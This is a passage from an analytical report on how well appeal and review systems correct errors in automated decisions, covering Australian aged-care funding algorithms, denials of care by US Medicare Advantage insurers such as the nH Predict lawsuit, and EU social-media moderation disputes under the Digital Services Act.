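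When someone in a nursing home challenges a funding level, the department has to arrange a new assessment. For care at home, the reviewer has to consider the original assessment report but does not have to interview the applicant again. The reviewer may miss an error in that report unless the applicant points it out, and the applicant may never have seen which answer caused the problem.

Internal review can take 90 days. If the department has not given notice of a decision by then, the law treats the original decision as affirmed, so an applicant can lose before anyone has finished reviewing the file. If the review succeeds, the new level normally starts on the day of the reviewer's decision, although the reviewer can name a different day. For someone already receiving care, 90 days on level 4 instead of level 5 costs about A$2,500. When the department corrects a mistake under its separate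 duty to do so, the change applies from the date of the original decision, but backdated funding cannot replace care the person has already missed, such as help with showering.

He could also apply for a new assessment, but the same algorithm would determine the result. The average wait for an assessment outside hospital was 53.5 days in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

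### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson published a 104-page report on the system on 26 October 2026. He found the department had administered it unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He said the IAT was a "technological black box" without more transparency. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

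He also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One called for automated decisions to be explained and open to review, and the other for a body to audit them.

Some of the ombudsman's criticisms concern the assessors who enter information into the software. The department did not enforce the quality controls in its contracts with assessment companies or check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. The ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. That would be a failure of control even if every complainant had eventually received the right level of support.

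Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong result. His report includes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. The complaint illustrates how a disputed priority can affect a family, but it isn't evidence of how common such disputes are. Anderson's strongest conclusions are about law, transparency and supervision, and they would hold even if the algorithm were fairly accurate.

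One of his ten recommendations is that parliament let assessment delegates, who hold the legal power to approve assessments, substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation but did not agree to it.

### The case for consistency

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument because human assessors differ. A generous one could move her clients up a level while a stricter colleague in the next town left similar people where they were, and families who argue well would probably do better. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If an assessor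 is generous to the client in front of her, people further back in the queue, whom she doesn't see, may wait longer.

However, the shortage may not be mainly one of money. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament from a small party, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae attributed the underspend to providers' limited capacity. This weakens the budget argument, but care must still be rationed because a nurse who spends an extra hour with one client cannot spend it with another.

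A bigger weakness is that the algorithm standardises only the last step, turning answers into a level. Two assessors can interview the same man and record different answers, particularly if the department has not checked their qualifications, and the software will then apply the same rules to both sets of answers. It can also give two people the same level because their answers match, even if the questionnaire captures one person's needs poorly. Removing the power to override may not remove discretion either. An assessor who knows which answers raise a level could adjust them until the result looks right to her, and this kind of override would leave no record.

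The department also points to its 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023. It used the assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to evidence at a Senate hearing, the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it, and did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. Trials of the questions could show whether assessors find them workable, but not whether level 4 funding is enough for a person on that level to live safely.

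To find that out, researchers would have to assess many people, record the care they received and see how they fared. According to Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. Hindustan Times also warns that the error rates of the 11 scales compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in separate scales can also partly cancel out. Only a comparison with people's actual needs would show which happens here. The article's suggestion that the algorithm may systematically give people less support than experts would is also untested.

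Parliament could allow overrides and still keep most of the consistency. Overrides can make decisions worse as well as better, so someone would need to check them. Delegates could give written reasons, and the department could audit assessors who override unusually often. If delegates kept raising the level of people with dementia who live with frail partners, the department would also learn where the algorithm was failing. The annual report under the Act must already include how many computer decisions officials replaced and what kinds of decision were wrong. Assessors are best placed to notice a bad result, but they currently cannot add to that count.

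### The new route and the proposals to go further

Rae conceded in July 2026 that there would be a way to review results in extenuating circumstances, and the government expects it to start in January 2027. Under the plan CareVision describes, a clinical delegate who thinks the funding does not reflect a person's needs can refer the case to the department. The assessor's disagreement would have some effect for the first time since assessors lost the override, and the older person would not have to spot the problem alone.

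Referral is weaker than the power Anderson recommended, because the delegate can only ask. Anderson doubted that it would be enough. When Rae announced it, the government had not yet decided who would qualify or how long the department could take, and the Older Persons Advocacy Network wanted independent advocates involved. If "exceptional" comes to mean rare, referral will do little for someone whose result contains an ordinary error of one level.

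Opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill that would restore assessors' discretion to vary results, require assessment notices to include an explanation of how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). Reassessment would be open to people who missed the 28-day deadline or never thought to ask for a review, although they would still have to request it.

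In November 2026 a Senate committee, in an interim report with 19 recommendations, also called for a change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate what people need. The government has commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the software began setting people's funding.

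## Appeals against refusals of care by American health insurers

Reviewers in Australian aged care changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but nobody knows how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong. American health insurers reverse a larger share of the refusals that patients appeal. Their figures cover millions of decisions, enough to work out how much the share of wrong refusals that are corrected depends on the refusals nobody contests.

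### From refusal to appeal

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has surgery on a broken hip, and her doctor wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where therapists would help her walk again. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, which is a privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Before she moves, the hospital has to ask her insurer to approve the stay, a step called prior authorization that insurers use to avoid paying for unnecessary care. Almost all Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, while traditional Medicare requires it for only a few.

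The insurer has a motive to be too strict. The government pays it a fixed amount per member each month, so it saves money if the woman goes home with a few physiotherapist visits instead. For-profit insurers were more likely than non-profit ones to refuse nursing facility stays, according to *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, in which the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, summarizes a federal report.

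Insurers can use algorithms at several points in a coverage decision. Software that handles incoming requests is probably one reason a typical answer now takes about a day. Other software predicts how much care a patient will need. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed nH Predict, which estimates a discharge date by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million others. Patients suing another insurer, Cigna, allege that its PxDx system let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. In January 2026, the government began testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states.

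If the insurer refuses the nursing stay, the woman or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it stands by the refusal, it must send the case to an outside body, the Independent Review Entity, even if she does nothing more. That body can make the insurer authorise the care. If she loses there too, she has two more levels of appeal and can then go to a federal court.

Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, also works largely through private plans. But when a Medicaid plan upholds its own refusal, the case normally ends there unless the patient requests a state hearing. The marketplaces, where people buy individual insurance under the Affordable Care Act, have no automatic outside review either.

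### How much an 81% overturn rate can hide

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation. A partial refusal might mean approving 10 therapy sessions out of 14. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. If *a* is the share appealed and *v* is the overturn rate, then:

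share of all refusals reversed = a × v = 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

That is about 380,000 reversals, and it leaves about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. How well review works depends on how many of those were wrong. Call that share *e*. The wrong refusals then consist of the ones insurers reversed, *av*, and the wrong ones among the unappealed, (1 − *a*)*e*:

corrected share = av ÷ (av + (1 − a)e)

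| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (e) | Wrong refusals left standing | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 100% |
| 10% | about 360,000 | 51% |
| 40% | about 1.5 million | 21% |
| 80.7% | about 2.9 million | 11.5% |

The overturn rate is 80.7% in every row. In the last row, unappealed refusals are wrong as often as insurers found the appealed ones to be, so review corrects only the errors that people appeal.

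The formula counts every reversal as a corrected error and every upheld refusal as a correct decision. It also counts partial reversals as full ones and leaves out how long patients waited. Wrongly upheld refusals probably matter least here, because insurers upheld only about 2% of all refusals on appeal, but treating every reversal as a corrected error is riskier.

There is some evidence about *e*. Physicians working for the federal health department's inspector general examined requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, according to a 2022 report described in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023). If 13% of the refusals in 2024 were wrong, and every reversal corrected one of them, review corrected 9.3 of every 13 errors, or 71%, and *e* would be about 4%. But if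 half of the reversals had some other cause, the corrected share falls to 36%. The 13% is also an average over all kinds of care in earlier years, and the rate may be much higher for some kinds.

### Who appeals, and why insurers change their minds

A doctor with limited time will probably contest the refusals that look most obviously wrong, which would make the unappealed ones sounder on average. But the woman with the broken hip might be confused after her operation and have no family nearby, so she could have an excellent case and never appeal. Doctors' choices would push *e* well below the overturn rate, while cases like hers would bring it closer to that rate.

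The inspector general's figures on care after a hospital stay show how misleading an overturn rate can be when appeal rates differ. They cover requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 and appear in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | All refusals reversed |
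|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rate on appeal for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for the other two kinds of care, but the share of all refusals that insurers reversed is only slightly higher. One would expect this if people appealed only the clearest mistakes about nursing facilities but appealed less certain cases for the other two. The three kinds of care differ in other ways, though, and the pattern does not hold across insurers. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of refusals in 2024, the lowest share among the large companies, and also had the lowest success rate, 51%. Kaiser is unusual, however, because it generally runs its own hospitals.

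New paperwork can also explain a reversal. The hospital may have left the physiotherapist's assessment out of the first request, so the insurer saw no evidence that the woman needed daily therapy and refused. On appeal, the hospital sends the assessment and the insurer agrees. She needed the care all along, but the first refusal may have been reasonable given what was in the file. KFF raises this possibility, but the published data give no reasons for reversals, so nobody can tell how common it is. It would not excuse an insurer entirely. If thousands of hospitals leave out the same document, the request form is probably unclear, and the insurer could have prevented the refusal with a phone call.

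HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that insurers initially refused some patients medically necessary nursing facility care, and that the 95% overturn rate on appeal raises concerns about refusals nobody appealed. The concern is reasonable, because even if unappealed refusals were only half as likely to be wrong as appealed ones, review would have corrected only about 31% of the errors.

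### Why 67% in 2025 may not be a fall

A new federal rule made insurers publish their prior authorization figures for 2025 on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them and reported that insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federally run marketplaces. KFF calculated the Medicare Advantage figure from different data than the 80.7% for 2024, so the difference between the two may not reflect a real fall.

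The 2024 figure comes from reports that all Medicare Advantage insurers must send to the government. For 2025, KFF used data from the six largest insurers, which had 69% of members, and counted appeals only for standard requests, because most insurers did not publish results for urgent ones. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each company's percentage by its membership.

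Weighting alone could produce a large gap. For example, one insurer might overturn 90% of 9,000 appealed refusals, while another with the same number of members overturns 40% of 1,000. Together they would overturn 8,500 of 10,000, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership would be 65%. Something similar may have happened in the real figures, since Kaiser, which receives few appeals, overturned 40% in 2025 and Centene more than 90%. Insurers may also have become less willing to overturn refusals, but these two numbers are not enough to tell.

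Neither set of figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not, so an insurer's high overturn rate could come from a bad model, a badly trained nurse or a missing document. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused with the help of AI. Social media platforms in Europe also publish overturn rates, which are just as hard to interpret.

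### Does automatic outside review make insurers look harder?

In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 82% of the refusals that patients appealed, while Medicaid plans overturned 36%. The inspector general suggested that automatic outside review could explain part of the gap through a "sentinel effect", in which insurers have a reason to examine appeals properly because they know an outsider will examine every refusal they uphold. This effect would also explain why the Independent Review Entity overturned only 9% of the refusals that reached it, since insurers would already have dropped the ones they could not defend.

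In KFF's less flattering explanation, insurers may expect few appeals and find it easier to concede them than to let a case go to the outside reviewer, because a reversal there lowers the plan's star rating, the government's public quality score. An insurer that refuses 100 nursing stays, receives 18 appeals and concedes them all still avoids paying for 82 stays, though it may pay for cheaper care instead. In this account, automatic outside review makes insurers concede more appeals, but it doesn't help patients who don't appeal.

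Careful internal review and a policy of conceding appeals could each explain why insurers reverse many refusals and outside reviewers reverse few. Careful reviewers would probably find a fair number of refusals justified. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility refusals. A rate that high looks more like a policy of conceding than careful review. If careful reviewers had found nearly every contested refusal wrong, it is hard to see why the company had not corrected its process for making initial decisions.

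Neither explanation accounts for why the same insurers, facing the same automatic review, upheld most of their refusals of stays in long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation facilities. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital and $24,000 for one in a rehabilitation facility, compared with $16,000 for one in a nursing facility. Insurers may defend refusals harder when more money is at stake, or the coverage rules may give them a better case. But the rules apply to all insurers, so they cannot explain why individual companies overturned anywhere from 14% to 86% of appealed rehabilitation refusals, a range reported in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

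Company policy can also produce a high overturn rate without automatic review. In Medicaid in 2025, UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed refusals, while the other large insurers with usable figures overturned between 22% and 48%. Medicaid and Medicare Advantage also serve different patients, who ask for different services. In 2019, Medicaid plans refused 12.5% of requests and Medicare Advantage insurers refused 5.7%, so the appeals came from different pools of cases.

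A sentinel effect may well exist, but these comparisons don't establish it. A better test would follow Medicaid plans in one state before and after the state made outside review automatic.

A stronger argument for automatic review is that patients rarely request one. Fourteen of the 37 states in the inspector general's study offered Medicaid patients an optional review by independent medical professionals, and patients used it for 5% of upheld refusals. At the study's average rates, 1,000 refusals would lead to 110 appeals. Plans would uphold about 70 of those, and three or four would reach the outside reviewers, who would reverse one or two. Only 2% of upheld refusals went to a state hearing, which every state must offer. Patients may have to assemble records, present a case and wait up to 90 days, and the hearing officer need not consult a doctor. In Medicare Advantage, every upheld refusal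 goes to an outside reviewer with no further effort from the patient.

Outside review sometimes produced control as well as redress. One state told the inspector general that it had used the reversals to find clinical criteria that repeatedly led to wrong refusals, and had raised them with the plans. The inspector general recommended that the federal government require automatic outside review in every state's Medicaid programme, but the agency responsible did not say whether it agreed.

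### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that began in November 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

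The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the company set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the days the model projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. They also allege that employees refused to give patients the model's reports because the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions and says medical directors make them. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, its health services business, Optum, describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need.

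The complaint's best-known allegation is that the model has a "90% error rate". This is an overturn rate, based on the plaintiffs' belief that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, the 90% would describe two refusals in every thousand and show very little about the other 998. However, the 0.2% comes from KFF data on marketplace plans in 2021, and appeals are far more common in Medicare Advantage.

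The inspector general's later figures support part of the allegation. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the June 2024 study, and insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. But naviHealth refused only 14% of these requests, so even if every refusal was wrong, it wrongly refused 14% of patients, not 90%. The figures also don't show what part nH Predict played in any decision, and they concern admission to a facility, while Lokken's insurer cut off care that had already begun.

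UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because none of the plaintiffs had completed the Medicare appeals process. That process started with an independent Quality Improvement Organization and had three further levels. The plaintiffs replied that the company had made it nearly impossible to finish. They said it promptly issued another refusal when a patient won, and paid the claim when an appeal came close to the end. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused the plaintiffs from completing the process (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He had to take their allegations as true at that stage, so his ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did any of this.

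If the allegations are correct, patients could win repeatedly without getting lasting redress or a court ruling that might help others. Australia's welfare department did something similar under Robodebt when it accepted its losses in unpublished tribunal decisions but kept averaging incomes to calculate debts.

Tunheim found that federal Medicare law overrode most of the claims, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the company broke a promise about who decides, and may not have to prove how often the model is wrong.

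The promise also gave the plaintiffs access to evidence. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records, including records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) connects the order to the contract claim, since the court had to know whether UnitedHealth had kept its promise. An individual appeal would not have uncovered these records, because it is only about whether one patient should get care.

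No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors or how accurate it is. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) requires the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. In the Cigna case, patients asked a California court in October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

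### What a late reversal cannot repair

The corrected share includes refusals that were overturned after the patient had spent the wait in the wrong place. People who appealed a nursing facility refusal waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. The woman with the broken hip would probably spend that time in hospital, where many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge. She would also start therapy later, which could affect how well she recovers.

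A refusal can do more harm when it stops care that has already started. The patient must pay for the facility herself or leave, and if she leaves, winning the appeal later cannot restore the weeks of therapy she missed. Tunheim accepted, again on the plaintiffs' allegations, that waiting could cause irreparable harm. He distinguished an earlier case in which the same court had found no such harm because the patient's benefits continued during the appeal. Continuing payment until the outside reviewer has ruled would protect patients in the same way as interim relief. Insurers would sometimes pay for care that turned out to be unnecessary, but over six days the cost would be modest compared with the possible harm to patients.

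Insurers object that the inspector general's figures are out of date. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the Medicare Advantage industry, told Fierce Healthcare for its report *OIG* that insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That should reduce delays if insurers dropped the requirements for care they used to refuse wrongly. If they mostly dropped them for care they nearly always approved, fewer doctors will fill in forms, but the number of wrong refusals will hardly change.

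Regulators could learn much more about *e* by having doctors examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The federal government already reviews a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals each year. In Medicaid, only 13 of the 37 states in the 2023 study did so regularly, and several of them found that plans had refused necessary care, such as health screening for children. The inspector general has also asked the government to collect data on each Medicare Advantage request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. Regulators could then see whether one contractor's refusals are repeatedly overturned on appeal, as naviHealth's were.

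Massachusetts has gone further. It made private insurers submit data by type of service, which showed that they approved most requests for some services. The state then banned prior authorization for a wide range of in-network care, including physiotherapy. Patients covered by the ban no longer risk a wrong refusal before that treatment starts, whether or not they would have appealed.

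## Appeals against social media moderation in the European Union

Social media users in the European Union can ask an independent body to review a platform's decision to remove a post, show it to fewer people or suspend an account. Unlike an outside reviewer in Medicare Advantage, who can make an insurer authorise care, the body cannot order the platform to do anything, or even make it hand over the disputed post. Software makes many moderation decisions and people make others, and the figures below do not separate the two.

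### From the first notice to a court

Suppose a wedding photographer in Ghent finds most of her customers on Instagram, and Instagram suspends her account. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires Instagram to send her a statement of reasons. This should include what the restriction is, how long it lasts, which rule she supposedly broke and how she can challenge the decision.

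Article 20 then gives her at least six months to complain to Instagram free of charge. Instagram must lift the suspension if her complaint shows that it was unjustified. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. It is less clear that anyone has to look at her photographs. Software might recommend rejecting her complaint, and an employee might approve that recommendation along with hundreds of others.

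Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with this body "in good faith" but does not have to follow its decision. Capital's *Facebook îți poate bloca sau închide contul*, which draws on guidance from the Romanian regulator, tells users to complain to the platform first. The dispute bodies' association, ODS Network, disagrees. Its *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) states that users can skip the internal complaint and that most platforms accept this. The photographer can also sue, though a lawsuit might cost more than the account is worth to her.

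People who report a post can use the same procedures if the platform leaves it up.

### 165 million complaints to the platforms

In the DSA's first two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to European Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). No court could have provided redress on that scale. As with American health insurers, though, the overturn rate doesn't show how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong.

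The total is about 226,000 complaints a day. At one minute each, the platforms together would need about 470 employees working eight-hour shifts every day to review them. Companies of this size could afford that, but a minute is little time to work out whether a comment in Slovak is a threat or a joke.

Facebook and Instagram also gave reviewers very little information about a complaint. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that users of both platforms could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. The photographer could have asked for a review but could not have told Instagram that the couple in the disputed picture had agreed to its publication. South Africa's rules for grant appeals had a similar effect. Meta, which owns both platforms, has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made the promise legally binding on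 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

People who want a platform to remove someone else's post may succeed less often than the 30% suggests. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested five large platforms from April 2024 to July 2025. It reported 301 posts it considered criminal and made 134 internal complaints (*Rights Without Reach*, 2025). Its success rate on complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to Arimont's parliamentary question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). The sample is small, and HateAid's lawyers chose the posts, so the fall may partly reflect harder cases.

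HateAid also noticed that TikTok often took exactly 30 minutes to decide, while X took only a few minutes. It suspects that software made these decisions. The DSA requires platforms to disclose this, but they had not done so. Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces both this requirement and the ban on fully automated complaint decisions. Outsiders can hardly check compliance with the ban, because a rejection looks much the same whether or not a person read the complaint.

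### What Appeals Centre Europe could see

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and about 12,400 of them were within its scope and contained enough information. Its staff ask the platform for the content and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. A decision took 65 days on average.

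In the 2,907 cases where the staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Nearly half of these cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, and the staff disagreed with 70% of those decisions. They disagreed with 708 of the other 1,474 decisions, or 48%. More than a third of the cases they examined came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on related problems. These organisations probably know the rules well and choose clear violations, so the 59% is not an estimate of how often platforms get moderation wrong.

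Even so, some results point to a real fault in moderation. One of the three organisations, digiQ, mostly submitted hateful posts in Slovak, and the staff found that 84% of the posts they examined broke the platform's rules. Platforms may well moderate Slovak less carefully than more widely spoken languages. Better filters or more Slovak-speaking moderators would help people who have never heard of the Appeals Centre.

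### How a user can win without a review

If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. It made 7,378 of these during the year, compared with 2,907 decisions based on the content. Including them raises the overturn rate sharply:

overturned after seeing the content = 1,714 ÷ 2,907 = 59%

overturned, including defaults = (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ (2,907 + 7,378) = 88%

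A default decision counts as a win for the user, but it shows only that the platform failed to send the evidence, not whether the platform was right. The Appeals Centre reports the two kinds of decision separately, but others do not always. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) summarised an earlier report as finding that more than three-quarters of platforms' decisions were overturned, without mentioning defaults. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explained that this figure included cases where the platform had sent nothing.

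The defaults are concentrated in one kind of dispute. The table's number for account suspensions is the total minus the other two kinds, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,100 |
| Removal of the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
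| Refusal to remove reported content | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |

By March 2026 users had sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. Platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases (about 3% of the in-scope requests). The Centre's staff can often follow a link to a post that is still online, but only the platform can show them what was on an account it has closed.

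If the staff had received the content in every case, and had overturned each kind of decision at the same rate as when they did see the content, they would have overturned about 47% of decisions overall. This estimate is rough. Platforms may be quicker to send evidence when they expect to win, in which case the true rate would be higher. They may also fail to find the content for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case.

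The photographer would probably get a message after about two months telling her that she has won, but her account would remain closed. She would not learn whether anyone thought her pictures had broken the rules. The Appeals Centre hears from frustrated users like her every week.

### Why platforms do not send the evidence

Platforms sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details that the platform and the Centre had agreed were enough to identify it. They also sometimes send only the short biography from the user's profile, which is of little use.

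Platforms also dispute whether Article 21 applies. It covers decisions based on information that a user has provided, and platforms argue that many suspensions are based on the user's "behaviour". ODS Network accepts this argument for some cases, such as using several accounts to inflate likes or logging in from a blocked device. But platforms have also applied it to people suspended for repeatedly posting forbidden content, and have excluded thousands of cases in this way. The network objects to this, and seems right to, because each strike against those users began with a decision about a post.

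Platforms have also argued that no dispute exists once a restriction has ended. In one example from the network, a platform removed a post about an election candidate on 26 November, five days before the vote, and restored it on 3 December. When the user went to a dispute body, the platform refused to take part because the post was back online. If regulators accepted this argument, a platform could avoid outside review by keeping its restrictions short, and a wrongly removed post might still count towards a later suspension.

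Platforms also have privacy concerns. When the Appeals Centre complained in 2025 that YouTube had sent it no content, YouTube replied that the centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube began sending content, so the obstacle was at least partly practical. The dispute bodies argue that the DSA and EU data protection law allow the exchange without a separate agreement.

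### How often platforms follow the rulings

Nobody can calculate how often platforms comply with the Appeals Centre's decisions, because platforms do not consistently tell the centre what they have done. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's artistic nude, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended. But the centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, and knows of only a "handful" that they implemented. The platforms rejected the others or did not answer.

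User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks compliance more closely. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that in 2025 the final outcome matched User Rights' position in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, and the other three for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

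The 64.9% includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change. By a stricter measure, complainants got what they wanted, such as the return of a post, in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. All these companies are subject to the same law, so non-binding review can evidently produce redress, but only if the company cooperates.

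Much of the redress comes before User Rights rules on a case. At the start, it sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites the platform to reconsider. Platforms reversed their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, although the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

The overturn rates at User Rights are as hard to interpret as those at the Appeals Centre in Dublin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. In disputes where it needed to see restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and users won nearly all of those. Even the 72.1% is well above the Appeals Centre's 59%, which could be because the two receive different cases or because User Rights is stricter with platforms.

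### Who pays, and whose standards apply

Eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies now compete for cases, and all are free to users. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. They argue, from the perspective of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, that this rewards bodies for how many cases they handle, not how well they decide them. Users choose the body, so one that charges them will lose cases to one that is free. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

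The incentive problem is real, especially since platforms also pay for default decisions, which probably take the least work. But if default decisions were free, platforms would save money by withholding evidence. A fee for users would discourage some hopeless complaints, and €10 would probably not stop the photographer. But the organisation that submitted hundreds of racist comments about footballers after a Champions League match in March 2026 would have had to pay thousands of euros. The Appeals Centre has so far examined 20 of those comments and found that Meta should have removed all 20.

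The Appeals Centre's funding also raises the question of whether it favours Meta. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The centre says it is independent of Meta and is now funded by a fee for each case. It has ruled against Facebook and Instagram many times, which makes such favouritism look unlikely.

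MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok warned in 2025, through the industry partnership, that the system risked inconsistency, abuse and rising costs. The companies wanted common standards of expertise and clearer fees. The dispute bodies say they have seen no worrying pattern of abuse. They promise to report their average fees by type of case, but say they should have to justify those fees only to the regulators that certify the bodies. Outsiders could then see the average fees but would find it harder to judge whether they are fair.

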